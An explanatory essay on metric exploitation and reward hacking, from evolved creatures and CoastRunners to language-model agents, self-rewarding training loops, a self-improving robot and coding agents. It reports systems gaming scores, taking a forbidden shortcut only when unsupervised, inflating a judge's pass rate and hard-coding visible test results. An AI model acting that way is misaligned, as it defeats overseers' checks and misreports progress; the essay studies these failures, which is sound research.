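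In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them by their average speed over the ground. He hoped for walking or crawling, but some grew tall and rigid and scored well by falling over, a few with a somersault. He stopped this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed. The score measured speed correctly but did not require creatures to move under their own power.

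The geometry helps explain why selection found this exploit. A stiff pole that falls flat moves its centre sideways by half its height, so every increase in height raises its average speed over a trial of fixed length. Walking requires limbs and well-timed movements together, and a creature with only one of these gains little. The score therefore rose smoothly as creatures moved towards the exploit, but not as they moved towards walking. The account doesn't mention a stall, and the exploit can be explained without one.

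Another search evolved programs whose output was supposed to match target files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, although they were still broken. One program had deleted the target files when it ran. With no files to compare, the scoring procedure gave full marks to that program and the others in the population.

This is a clear case of exploitation causing a stall. Once every program has a perfect score, selection can no longer favour programs that work, so any further real progress happens only by chance.

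In the third case, Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop mutations from making them copy faster. He used a gate that tested each new mutant in isolation and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. The copying rate stayed level for a while, then began to rise again. The test always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed.

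After Ofria made the test inputs look like the ordinary ones, organisms evolved that used their faster methods only some of the time. An organism that happened to run slowly during the test passed it, and could still copy itself faster afterwards. This was metric exploitation, because the test kept giving acceptable results while the organisms in the main population got faster. Ofria had deliberately used the test to produce the plateau that came before, so the plateau doesn't show that a shortage of legitimate improvements led to the exploit.

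### The boat that circled for points

The boat race mentioned earlier comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained a reinforcement-learning agent to play CoastRunners, a game in which people normally try to finish a race quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for making progress around it. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well.

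The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, travelled the wrong way and didn't finish the race, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. This is metric exploitation, but OpenAI doesn't report how the agent's racing changed during training, so we can't tell whether it stalled before it began exploiting the score.

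Circling earned more than anyone could get by completing the course normally, so it was not a local optimum of the score. A better search would not have favoured racing. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to guide learning, and notes that such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based".

A potential-based reward gives each position a value Φ and pays only for the change in value:

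extra reward = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

This version has no discounting, so later rewards count as much as earlier ones. If Φ is the distance along the course, moving forward earns points and moving back loses them, so circling back to the same spot earns zero. The points for hitting targets came with no such penalty, and the agent could collect them without limit. The correction works only if the designer can specify progress, which is easy on a racecourse and much harder for an essay.

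### Language models on small grids

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) repeats this kind of test with language models. It converts to text nine small grid environments that Leike and colleagues designed in 2017. The models saw a map and a list of possible moves, but no description of the aim. An observed reward served as the metric, and a hidden reward measured how well the models did what the designers wanted.

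Before any training on the grids, GPT-5-mini played a version of the boat race with arrow tiles around a track. After step 36 it moved back and forth between two cells, repeatedly collecting the reward for one arrow, and continued even though its written reasoning mentioned the repetition. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a larger open model, completed laps and averaged a hidden reward of 48.4, compared with 12.7 for GPT-5-mini.

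The researchers then used GRPO to train four versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on four of the environments, where the untrained models had scored near the bottom.

| Environment | Result of training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | 7B and 14B models moved back and forth; observed reward about 22, hidden near 0 | Metric exploitation |
| Absent Supervisor | Models took a forbidden shortcut; observed reward about 40 and hidden about 25 at 14B | Partial improvement with exploitation |
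| Island Navigation | Models up to 7B headed for the water instead of the goal | Stall |
| Distributional Shift | Reward rose steadily, in training and in validation | Improvement |

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to the models' competence. A model that understands the map pursues the nearest reward at once, GRPO reinforces that behaviour, and the model never tries the better alternative. This explanation fits Island Navigation best, where the observed and hidden rewards are the same, so the models have no error in the reward to exploit but still settle on a poor strategy. Each step costs a point and entering the water ends the episode, so an attempt that ends quickly in the water scores better than one that wanders for a long time. One 14B run reached the goal and scored about 45, but other runs of the same size didn't reach it.

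Boat Race is a less convincing example of a local optimum. In the 2017 version, entering an arrow tile in the right direction earns 3 points and each step subtracts 1. A lap has eight steps and four arrows, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4 points. An agent that moves back and forth for eight steps also enters an arrow four times and earns 4. The new results fit this calculation: the model that completed laps received a reward of 24, and those that oscillated received about 22. The intended strategy scores hardly better than the exploit, so training barely favors it.

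In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile, which the observed reward penalises only when a supervisor is present. The paper reports that the models never discovered the safe route, but the 14B model appears to have found it, if the penalties are those of the original design, where crossing loses 30 points and a supervisor is present half the time. Under those penalties, its observed reward near the maximum of 40 implies that it avoided the tile when supervised, and its hidden reward, 15 points lower, implies that it took the shortcut whenever it was unsupervised. That strategy would earn the highest possible observed reward, so the model would not have failed to explore.

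This helps to explain why the attempted remedies failed:

- **Finer credit.** A method called GiGPO compares whole attempts, as GRPO does, and also compares individual steps taken from the same position. It produced the same results as GRPO in the two environments where the researchers compared them.
- **Prompts to explore.** Telling the model to consider unexplored areas delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it.
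- **A longer memory.** Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two made no difference there either.
- **An entropy bonus.** A small bonus for varied outputs changed nothing important, and one ten times larger made the outputs incoherent.

None of these alters what the metric rewards. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut still earns more reward when the supervisor is absent, however thoroughly the model explores. In Island Navigation, exploration could have helped, but varying individual words doesn't make a model follow a long alternative route.

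The hidden reward can mislead too. In another environment, it was high for agents that didn't resist being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch-off tile for an object to collect. An agent can therefore score well on a held-out check for reasons that have little to do with what the designers hoped to find.

### How far the analogy with language models goes

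Like the training of language models, these systems select on a score and reuse whatever scored well. The program that deleted its target files and the models that rewrote their tests in Countdown-Code exploited the same kind of error, a scoring setup that let them change what they were checked against.

But these systems differ in how they propose candidates. In ordinary evolutionary search, the rule for making random changes stays the same however well the candidates score. Training a language model changes the model that proposes candidates, so each success also alters what it tries next. The loss of entropy described earlier has no exact counterpart in a search with a fixed mutation rule, although a population can lose variety in other ways. Eurisko lies between the two, because it learned rules that guided its later changes.

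Prior knowledge also matters a great deal. Lenat's random changes nearly always ruined a 60-line piece of code, whereas a current language model can rewrite code of that length and keep it working. Where AM stalled is therefore a poor guide to where a coding agent will stall. The grid experiments suggest that knowledge can create a different obstacle, because a competent model can settle on an adequate strategy before trying many others.

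A language model can also reason about how it is being scored. Ofria's organisms needed many generations of chance mutations to evolve a response to the test inputs. Beigi and colleagues' coding model could explain how an exploit would work about 60 steps before it was hacking regularly. A model that can read its test file may not need to find the flaw by chance, so capable models can probably discover exploits faster than the evolutionary cases suggest.

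The same ability lets designers try stating the goal, a remedy they couldn't have used on the CoastRunners agent. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct that its objective in Boat Race was to complete laps, its average hidden reward rose from −9 to 22 without any training. That was less than half of what the Thinking version achieved with no instructions. Çağatan and Zhao did not test whether the benefit would persist through training on the flawed reward.

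## Models that reward their own answers

Many tasks have no answer key or reliable scoring program, so some loops take the reward from the model being trained or from a similar model. The reward can be agreement among the model's answers, a judge's verdict on each answer, or the probability the model assigns to its own text. Models trained this way sometimes improve as fast as models trained with an answer key. But nothing outside the models ties the reward to the truth, so the reward can keep rising after the answers stop improving.

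### Reward by majority vote

Self-rewarded training, a reinforcement-learning method from 2025, replaces the answer key with a vote. The model answers each maths problem 32 times. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. The most common answer is right more often than a single attempt, so the model can learn from the vote even though it produced all the answers.

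The method's developers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, and tested it on competition problems. Early in training, it improved about as much as a model trained on true answers. On DAPO, a large set of hard problems, test accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed while the reward jumped, whereas accuracy kept improving with true answers. By step 1,200, the collapsed model gave the answer 1 to every problem, along with some incoherent text.

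The early gains come from making the model's most common answer to each problem more frequent. Suppose a model solves one problem on 60% of attempts. On a second problem, it gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) offers a proof that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1. Accuracy then approaches 100% on the first problem and zero on the second. The average rises from 45% to 50%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem, however often it tries.

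Chance matters too, because each vote uses only 32 attempts. At the start, the right answer to the second problem would win about one vote in four, and a few early wins could shift the training towards it. But problems like the second one are common in difficult sets. Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions to complex reasoning problems are often in the minority, so the vote systematically undervalues them.

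*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that majority voting brought lasting improvement only to models specialised in mathematics. A general model with 3 billion parameters, trained on science questions, improved at first, then collapsed towards a single output after 500 steps.

### Why one answer to every question scores perfectly

The average reward on a problem reaches its maximum of 1 when all 32 answers agree, whichever answer they agree on. A model that solves every problem therefore gets a perfect score, but so does one that makes the same mistake each time it sees a given problem, or one that answers "1" to everything. The constant answer is an optimum of the reward, tied with the policy the designers want.

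The vote can't break this tie, so the outcome depends on which policy training reaches first. The developers suggest that training drifts to the constant answer when that is simpler than solving the task. Shared weights probably help the constant answer spread, because always answering 1 produces agreement even on problems the model has never seen, while a correct method works only on the problems it fits. The developers penalised KL divergence from the original model, but this didn't prevent the collapse.

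The choice of training problems made a large difference:

| Problems used for training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| DAPO | Rises, then collapses |
| The easiest third of DAPO | Rises, with no collapse in three passes through the data |
| MATH-12K, an easier set | Rises about as much as with true answers, with no collapse |
| The 30 test problems of AIME 2024 themselves | Rises slightly, then levels off |

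On the 30 AIME problems, the model settled on one fixed response to nearly every problem. The votes were then almost unanimous, so the reward barely guided training and the loop stalled. On the easiest third of DAPO, the average reward quickly reached about 0.9, so a shortcut could add little. On the full DAPO set, the model's answers to many problems still varied, so answering 1 everywhere could raise the reward substantially. This matches Wu and Tang's finding that models exploit a metric sooner when honest reward is scarce. However, training on easy problems may only postpone the collapse, which the developers acknowledge could still happen with more training.

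They also tried taking the votes once, from the original model, and keeping the winning answers as fixed labels. Answering 1 is then rewarded only where the label is 1. Training became much more stable and reached comparable accuracy, so updating the votes brought little benefit in that experiment. But fixed labels keep the original model's mistakes, even as the trained model improves.

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) still uses votes but relies on them less. It counts every answer in proportion to its frequency instead of rewarding only the most common one, and it penalises all attempts on a problem where no answer has much support. This addresses weak majorities, but a penalty for low agreement would not catch a model that had already come to answer 1 to every problem, because its answers would agree completely.

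### The gap between the judge and the truth

A judge can read the working as well as the answer, and it can reject an answer that all the attempts share. But it can also accept a wrong answer that looks convincing. In 2024, Pan and colleagues found that scores became inflated in self-refinement, where a model judges and revises its own output while its weights stay fixed. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured what happens when the judge's verdicts are also used to train the model.

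In each round, the open model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 questions from the GSM8K training set. The model then judged its answers without seeing the true ones, and DPO trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning mode when it wrote the answers, which kept its accuracy low and left many errors that the judge could accept. A separate program compared the answers with the true ones, but neither the judge nor the training used its results.

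Averaged over three random seeds, the judge's pass rate on all 1,319 test questions rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In a longer, five-round test, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy remained roughly flat.

The difference between the pass rate and accuracy depends on how the judge treats right and wrong answers. Let a be accuracy, f the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts) and m the false-negative rate (the share of right answers that it rejects). Then

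pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

and subtracting a gives

gap = (1 − a)f − a·m

Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected about 3.6% of right ones. The formula gives 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507, which matches the difference between 71.6% and 20.9%. Training widened the gap to 73.5 points, mainly by raising f.

The gap is at most 1 − a, because f can't exceed 1 and m can't fall below 0. This bound holds for any judge at any moment, since a pass rate can't exceed 100%. Zhou calls it falsifiable, but that is true only if a is the accuracy before training, because the gap could then exceed 1 − a if training made the model less accurate. How close the gap comes to the bound varies from case to case.

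| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| 8B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| 4B, maths, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| 4B, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | Not reported |

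When the model was allowed to reason, the gap was small mainly because it made few mistakes. The judge still accepted more than half of those mistakes. A loop that looks safe on problems its model can already solve could therefore develop a large gap on harder ones, which are often the reason for running the loop.

Two further tests help identify the cause. In the first, Zhou had the original, untrained judge mark answers to 128 test questions from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers had changed rather than the judge's standards. The later wrong answers that it accepted were tidy and on average shorter than before, but contained incorrect arithmetic. In the second test, training rewarded only answers that exactly matched the true one. The gap then moved by less than one point, and accuracy rose by three points.

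Exploitation didn't occur in every run. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, as both writer and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with three random seeds and didn't rise with the other two. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the five runs. Llama-3.1-8B had a smaller gap than Qwen, as we would expect from the formula, because it accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers before training.

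### Why more judges didn't solve the problem

The training appears to have done more than exploit quirks of one judge, because other judges also accepted more of the model's wrong answers. Zhou gave the Qwen model's wrong answers to judges that had not influenced the training. The share that Gemma-3-12B accepted rose from 76% to 92%, and for the larger Qwen3-14B it rose from 57% to 77%. For Llama-3.1-8B it rose only from 48% to 57%, but that judge also began to reject more of the right answers.

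Requiring agreement among several judges helped less than one might hope. A panel that accepted an answer only when the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all did still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training in one run, and 65% on average over three. Zhou attributes this to a blind spot that the judges share, because they all respond to how plausible an answer looks. But shared errors account for only part of the 55%. If the three judges had made their errors independently, the panel would still have accepted

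0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 ≈ 47%

of the wrong answers. Most of the failure came from each judge accepting too much.

Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, while accuracy stayed the same. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in that reward, also rose, from 56% to 85%.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* gives a more favourable account of ensembles. It describes a loop in which a confidently wrong model rewards, and so reinforces, its own mistake. It reports that rewards from an ensemble of models make training more stable and improve reasoning. The method also mixes two kinds of reward signal and selects training examples by how much the models disagree, so it's unclear how much the ensemble contributes by itself.

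### Making the judge answer first

A more effective repair is to make the judge write down its own final answer before making any comparison, and to count a candidate as accepted only if the two answers match. Zhou first told the Qwen judge only to solve the problem itself and to reject an answer if uncertain, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. With the written answer and the matching rule, it accepted 1.2%, although it could see the candidate throughout.

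If the judge reaches its answer independently, it accepts a wrong candidate only when it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate:

f ≤ 1 − s

where s is the share of those problems that the judge solves. This judge solved 93% of them, so f should have been at most 7%. The 71.9% under the earlier instruction shows that the candidate was influencing the judge's verdict, even though the prompt asked for an independent solution. Hiding the candidate until the judge had finished also worked, with a false-positive rate of about 1%.

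The same bound shows that the repair is weakest on problems at the edge of the model's ability. A judge that can't solve a problem has a low s, and the bound then offers little protection. Zhou tested this without any training, by having a judge choose the best of 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and comparing its verdicts with hidden unit tests. Answering first reduced the gap from 38 points to 23 with an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 points to 64 with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

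When Zhou based the training reward on the judge's independent solution, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers over three runs, but accuracy stayed about the same, so the loop stalled instead of exploiting its metric. The judge was allowed to reason and solved 93% of the problems, while the answering model, with its reasoning suppressed, solved about 20%. A developer with such a judge could use its solutions directly as an approximate answer key.

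The evidence covers models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the training experiments are mostly short runs on grade-school maths. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, which essays and research plans don't have. In the Gemma experiments, the independent solver could use its reasoning mode and eight times as many tokens as the ordinary judge, so its better results there may partly reflect longer reasoning.

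### A late collapse, and a few true answers

A judge's reward can also work well for a long time before it fails. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K. The reward was the log of the probability that an evaluator gave to "Yes" when asked a single question, "Is the answer correct?" In the main experiment, the evaluator was the model itself, with its current weights.

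Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, closely following a run that used true answers as the reward. This result held across six trials, which is good evidence that a model's own judgement can bring out a great deal of ability without labels.

When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic and no longer dealt with the problem. They repeated the final answer or asserted that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The researchers compare this to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree regardless of the question.

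Changing the evaluator didn't remove the problem. In shorter runs, a frozen copy of the original model gave about the same accuracy as the live one, while accuracy peaked and then declined with frozen evaluators from two other model families. Averaging the rewards of four evaluators smoothed the reward curve but didn't prevent the late collapse, because the model learned stock phrases that most of the evaluators rewarded.

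A small number of correct answers did help. Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for a fraction of the training problems. Accuracy remained stable through the extended run when that fraction was 10%, and declined only slightly when it was 1%.

They suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's notion of correctness. The reward is the log of a probability, which has no lower limit, and this may also explain why so few known answers are enough. Suppose stock phrases with a wrong answer raise the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 when the evaluator isn't given the true answer, which adds about 0.1 to the reward. When it is given the true answer, that probability might fall to one in a million, which lowers the reward by almost 14. If the evaluator is given the true answer for 1% of problems, the phrases add 0.09 to the average reward and subtract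 0.14, so they lower it overall. If the probability fell only to one in a thousand, they would subtract just 0.07 and so raise the average reward. With true answers for 10% of problems, the phrases lower the average reward by a wide margin in both cases.

If the reward were the probability itself, a 1% share wouldn't be enough, because the phrases would gain 0.09 on average and lose only about 0.01. A few true answers may therefore not help in loops that use a different or rescaled reward.

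The studies by Zhou and by Rentschler and Roberts used the same problem set and models of the same family and size, yet accuracy stayed at 20% in one and passed 90% in the other. The most likely reason is that the model that passed 90% was allowed to reason, so it could raise its reward by solving more problems. When reasoning was suppressed, making errors more convincing was an easier way to get a higher score from the judge. The studies also used different training methods, so the comparison doesn't prove this. But the late collapse came only after accuracy had levelled off, which fits the argument that exploitation becomes more likely as real gains run out.

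A model can also judge things that an answer key misses. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave the model the true answer with each problem during training, then a random answer at test time. Models rewarded by the answer key, or by an evaluator asked about correctness, learned to justify whatever answer they received. When the evaluator was asked instead whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, the model solved over 80% of the test problems despite the random answers. In this experiment, the answer key was easier to exploit than the question about logic, which described the goal better.

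### What the guarantees for self-rewarding cover

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that repeated self-rewarding stabilises a model and that the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. This seems at first to conflict with the collapses above.

In their analysis, the reward for a response is the log of the probability that the current model gives to it. Each round samples pairs of responses and trains the next model with a version of DPO that keeps it near the current one. After T rounds with n examples each, the share of prompts on which the model gives its own most likely response a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

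(1/(γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here c is the lowest probability that any model in the run gives to its top response on any prompt. The margin γ is the smallest log ratio between the top response and the runner-up. The term κ₀ describes the starting model, and is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of its top response.

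The proof assumes that c and γ are above zero, that the pull towards the current model is weak, and that the class of models contains the exact solution to the training problem. It doesn't assume that the top response is correct, and the bound doesn't depend on correctness. Fu and colleagues state that the early rounds make the model agree with itself and are not meant to fit an outside preference.

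So the theorem can hold while the model converges on a wrong answer. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% and a third answer 25%. With the sharpening formula given earlier and β = 1, each round squares these probabilities and rescales them. After five rounds, the model gives the wrong answer 98.6% of the time. Its confidence never falls below 40% and the margin never disappears. A smaller β would produce the same result in fewer rounds.

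The bound also offers less than the description suggests. Because c covers the starting model as well as the later ones, the reciprocal of the starting model's confidence is at most 1/c on every prompt, so √κ₀ is at most 1/√c. The part of the bound that shrinks with more rounds is therefore never larger than the other part, and more rounds can at most halve the bound. A weak starting model also makes c small, which keeps the other part large however many rounds are run.

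For long texts, c can be extremely small. If a model gives each token of its top response a probability of 0.9, a 200-token response has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Then 1/√c is nearly 38,000, and each round would need more than a billion examples for the bound to guarantee anything. The theorem is more informative for short answers or models that are already confident.

None of the failed experiments used the theorem's reward, so they don't refute it. Self-rewarded training rewards agreement on the final answer, while the other two loops reward a judge's verdict. No one reported c and γ for those runs, either. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't directly explain the successes, including Yuan and colleagues' gains with a self-scoring model.

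A closer comparison is training on self-certainty, a measure of how confident a model is in its own output. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports that this reward caused performance to collapse in every setting tested. Self-certainty isn't the same as the log-probability that Fu and colleagues analyse, but both favour a model's confidence whether or not its answer is correct.

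The collapsed majority-vote model nearly meets the theorem's criterion for success, since it was almost certain of its final answer to every problem. It does not meet it only because the theorem applies to whole responses, and the text around the final answer had become incoherent.

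## Agents that rewrite their own code and skills

Loops that edit an agent's code or skills should be easier to diagnose than loops that train weights, because people can read what changed. But a loop can still accept one apparent improvement after another without the agent getting better at the task, and this failure is hard to see from the edits.

### A robot with 57 accepted changes and no success

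*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes such a loop, run on a simulated household robot for 123 rounds over several weeks. The target task was to move mustard and mayonnaise from a kitchen counter to the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about fifteen steps. In each round the robot attempted its tasks, and an evaluator with full access to the simulator judged each step. A coding agent then received the failures, with camera images, and rewrote the skills involved, such as finding or grasping an object. It could also request an outside model, such as one that plans arm movements, and a second agent would find and install it. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and, from round 76, on GPT-6 Astra.

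The gate first replayed the recorded failure to check whether the change fixed it. It then compared the new version with the old one in fresh scenes and on a task the coding agent had no access to. People were allowed to repair the evaluators, the tests and the loop's memory, but not to write skills.

The loop accepted 57 changes to the skills and registered new or repaired models 86 times. The robot never completed the fridge task in 486 attempts, or a simpler cabinet task in 256. It got an item into a sink in 14 of 230 attempts, but in nine of those an intermediate step had failed. Usually the gripper had opened in the wrong place and the object happened to fall in.

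Progress by the loop's own measure also stalled. The loop had accepted 55 of the 57 changes by round 102. After that, the agents mainly added outside models, and the robot never called any of the eleven they first added in rounds 114 to 121.

### Why the fixes gathered at the first step

Let pⱼ be the probability that step j succeeds once all the earlier steps have succeeded. A task with m steps then succeeds with probability

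S = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

Even at 90% per step, a fifteen-step task succeeds only about 21% of the time. If a change raises the reliability of step j by Δpⱼ and affects nothing else, the task's success rate rises by

ΔS = (p₁ × … × pⱼ₋₁) · Δpⱼ · (pⱼ₊₁ × … × pₘ)

so unreliable steps before or after step j shrink the benefit. Wang offers this as part of the reason why the loop got stuck at the start of the task. But the discount applies to the first step too, because its benefit depends on every later step. Suppose a task has three steps that each work 20% of the time, so that it succeeds in 0.8% of attempts. Doubling the reliability of any one step raises that to 1.6%, whichever step it is.

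In 100 attempts at this three-step task, the robot tries the first step 100 times, the second about 20 times and the third about 4 times. The loop therefore produces many failures of the first step and many chances to test a fix for it, but almost no information about the third. Wang calls this "frontier lock".

The fridge task was an extreme case. In rounds 66 to 123, 57% of attempts failed at the first step, and only two of 224 reached the sixth, so the loop produced evidence about that step about once in 29 rounds. Of the 57 accepted changes, 51 concerned perception, which comes first in every task.

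The gate had the same difficulty. In round 60 it tested a new grasping skill in six fresh scenes, but in five of them the robot never reached the grasping step. In round 118 the loop accepted a grasping change that had beaten the old version in repeated comparisons, including one on the unseen task, but the next 60 attempts all failed, regardless of task.

By the earlier definitions, the robot was on a plateau, not at a peak. Its success rate on the fridge task stayed at zero whichever skill the loop improved, so it could not guide the search. Scoring each step separately did guide the search, but it also added many more metrics that could be wrong.

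### Three conditions for a useful change

Wang proposes three conditions that decide whether an accepted change will help. The description of the failure must identify its real cause (representability), the agent must be able to make a change that fixes it (expressibility), and the test must distinguish a better version from a worse one (resolvability). The table gives Wang's verdicts on four of the robot's problems.

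| Problem | Cause described correctly? | Fix within reach? | Test able to detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object out of view | After a repair by people | Yes | Yes |
| Finding "the top shelf" | After a repair by people | No | No |
| Keeping hold of an object | No | Yes | No |
| Getting within reach | No | Yes | Yes |

The condiments started outside the robot's view, but the evaluator at first reported only that the robot had picked the wrong object, so the agent re-ranked the objects the robot could see. After people changed the evaluator to report that no camera showed the target, the agent requested a model for choosing viewpoints, found a bug in it and built a skill for looking around. Wang writes that out-of-view failures then disappeared. However, the round-by-round record lists the same diagnosis many times afterwards, and one sink attempt still failed that way in the last round, so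 the repair was less durable than Wang's account suggests. The episode is still good evidence that an accurate description of the failure changed what the agent tried.

The top shelf was harder because the robot's vision models could find shelves but couldn't tell which was the top one. The agent tried to make up for this with geometric rules, until the skill for finding regions had 33 adjustable thresholds in about 3,000 lines of code. For one version of the problem, the loop had recorded two failures, each from a different scene. Over 27 attempts, the agent's changes fixed the first failure in every trial and the second in none.

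The gate could never have accepted a change that fixed only one of the two recorded cases, because it required a change to fix at least 60% of them. This threshold stopped the loop from adopting rules that fitted a single scene. But it also rejected every partial fix before the gate could test it in fresh scenes, which might have shown whether the rules were useful more generally.

Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters that processes images and text together, offered a better solution. When Wang showed it four recorded views, it located the top shelf correctly in all of them. The agent could request such a model, but the loop mistakenly treated 88 proposals containing requests as code changes. It tested them, found that they didn't make the robot do anything and recorded them as failed attempts. More than half of these proposals concerned the fridge shelves. The agent later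 declined 15 times to work on the problem because its records showed that it had already made the request. After people repaired this fault, the agents installed suitable models, but no skill used them.

So a loop can be unable to reach a fix even when the permitted changes include it. The instructions also affected whether the agent proposed changes at all. After people added a warning that the gate rejects repairs tied to one scene, the agent stopped proposing changes for two rounds. With a later note that rejected attempts would serve as the starting point for new ones, nearly every attempt again produced an edit.

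Test results also varied from run to run. When the gate repeated 36 comparisons in which the old and new versions had given different results, 16 of the differences didn't recur. In rounds 40 to 65 it accepted 22 changes that had tied every comparison in fresh scenes. The only improvement those changes had shown was on failures the agent had already seen, so many of them may have done nothing else.

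### Stopping on the surface of a sphere

For much of the run, the evaluator counted a target as reachable if it was within 0.85 metres of the base of the robot's arm, although the region an arm can reach isn't a sphere. The agent's approach skill learned to park the robot with the target right at that limit. In 276 recorded successes, the distance was between 0.849 and 0.850 metres, and the grasps that followed could not reach their targets.

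Wang doesn't call this reward hacking in the adversarial sense, because the agent did what the evaluator required. It is still metric exploitation in the broader sense that requires no intention, since the agent passed the step without putting the robot where it could grasp anything.

A stopping rule could explain the precision more simply than a search for the evaluator's weak point. A program that drives towards a target and stops as soon as the target counts as reachable will always stop at the boundary. The same program might have worked well if the boundary had been accurate. The argument that stalling leads to exploitation requires an error within the loop's reach, and there was one here, but the record doesn't show that the agent came to exploit it because it was short of real improvements.

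All of this comes from one run in one simulated kitchen, with no comparison runs. People made 113 repairs to the evaluators, tests and memory during the run, about two for every accepted change, and changed the model or its settings twice. Wang concludes that the coding agent was rarely the bottleneck, but concedes that a different agent might have solved the task. The run can't show how much each of the three conditions contributed to the stall, so they are best read as a checklist for diagnosing a stalled loop.

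### Visible tests and hidden tests

Wang argues that software meets the three conditions with almost no extra effort, because a failing test shows what caused the failure and is easy to repeat. Studies of coding agents support only part of this, since a test can be exact and still cover the wrong things. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper by researchers at the company Weco, compared scores that an agent could see with scores that it couldn't. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint the paper in their larger study, *SpecBench*.

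Three models each spent 100 steps improving programs. In 43 KernelBench tasks, they had to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of the program alone, and the hidden score was the training speed of a whole neural network that used it. In ten ALE-Bench problems, on topics such as scheduling and packing, the visible score used a few of the test cases and the hidden score used all of them. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved but the hidden one didn't.

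| Model | KernelBench results counted as hacking | ALE-Bench results counted as hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a hidden gain grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. This fits the idea that real gains run out first and the loop then raises its score by exploiting errors in its metric.

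But the definition also includes real improvements. If a program accounts for 2% of a network's training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 1% faster, and ordinary variation between measurements could hide that. The paper does describe exploits, such as programs specialised to the few input sizes in the visible test, but the percentages don't separate them from real gains that were too small to matter.

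The researchers also asked the model to review its own history for signs of exploitation. On KernelBench, two ways of triggering the review lowered the average exploitation rate from 78.5% to about 60%, and two others did not improve it. On ALE-Bench, a review after every new best score raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

*SpecBench* uses 30 longer tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features. Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, regardless of how they scored on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden scores was wider on larger tasks. Its 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though task size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

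In one run, the agent was building a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can execute. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search later abandoned this version, which still had room to improve, because a program that stored the expected results of the visible tests scored higher. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

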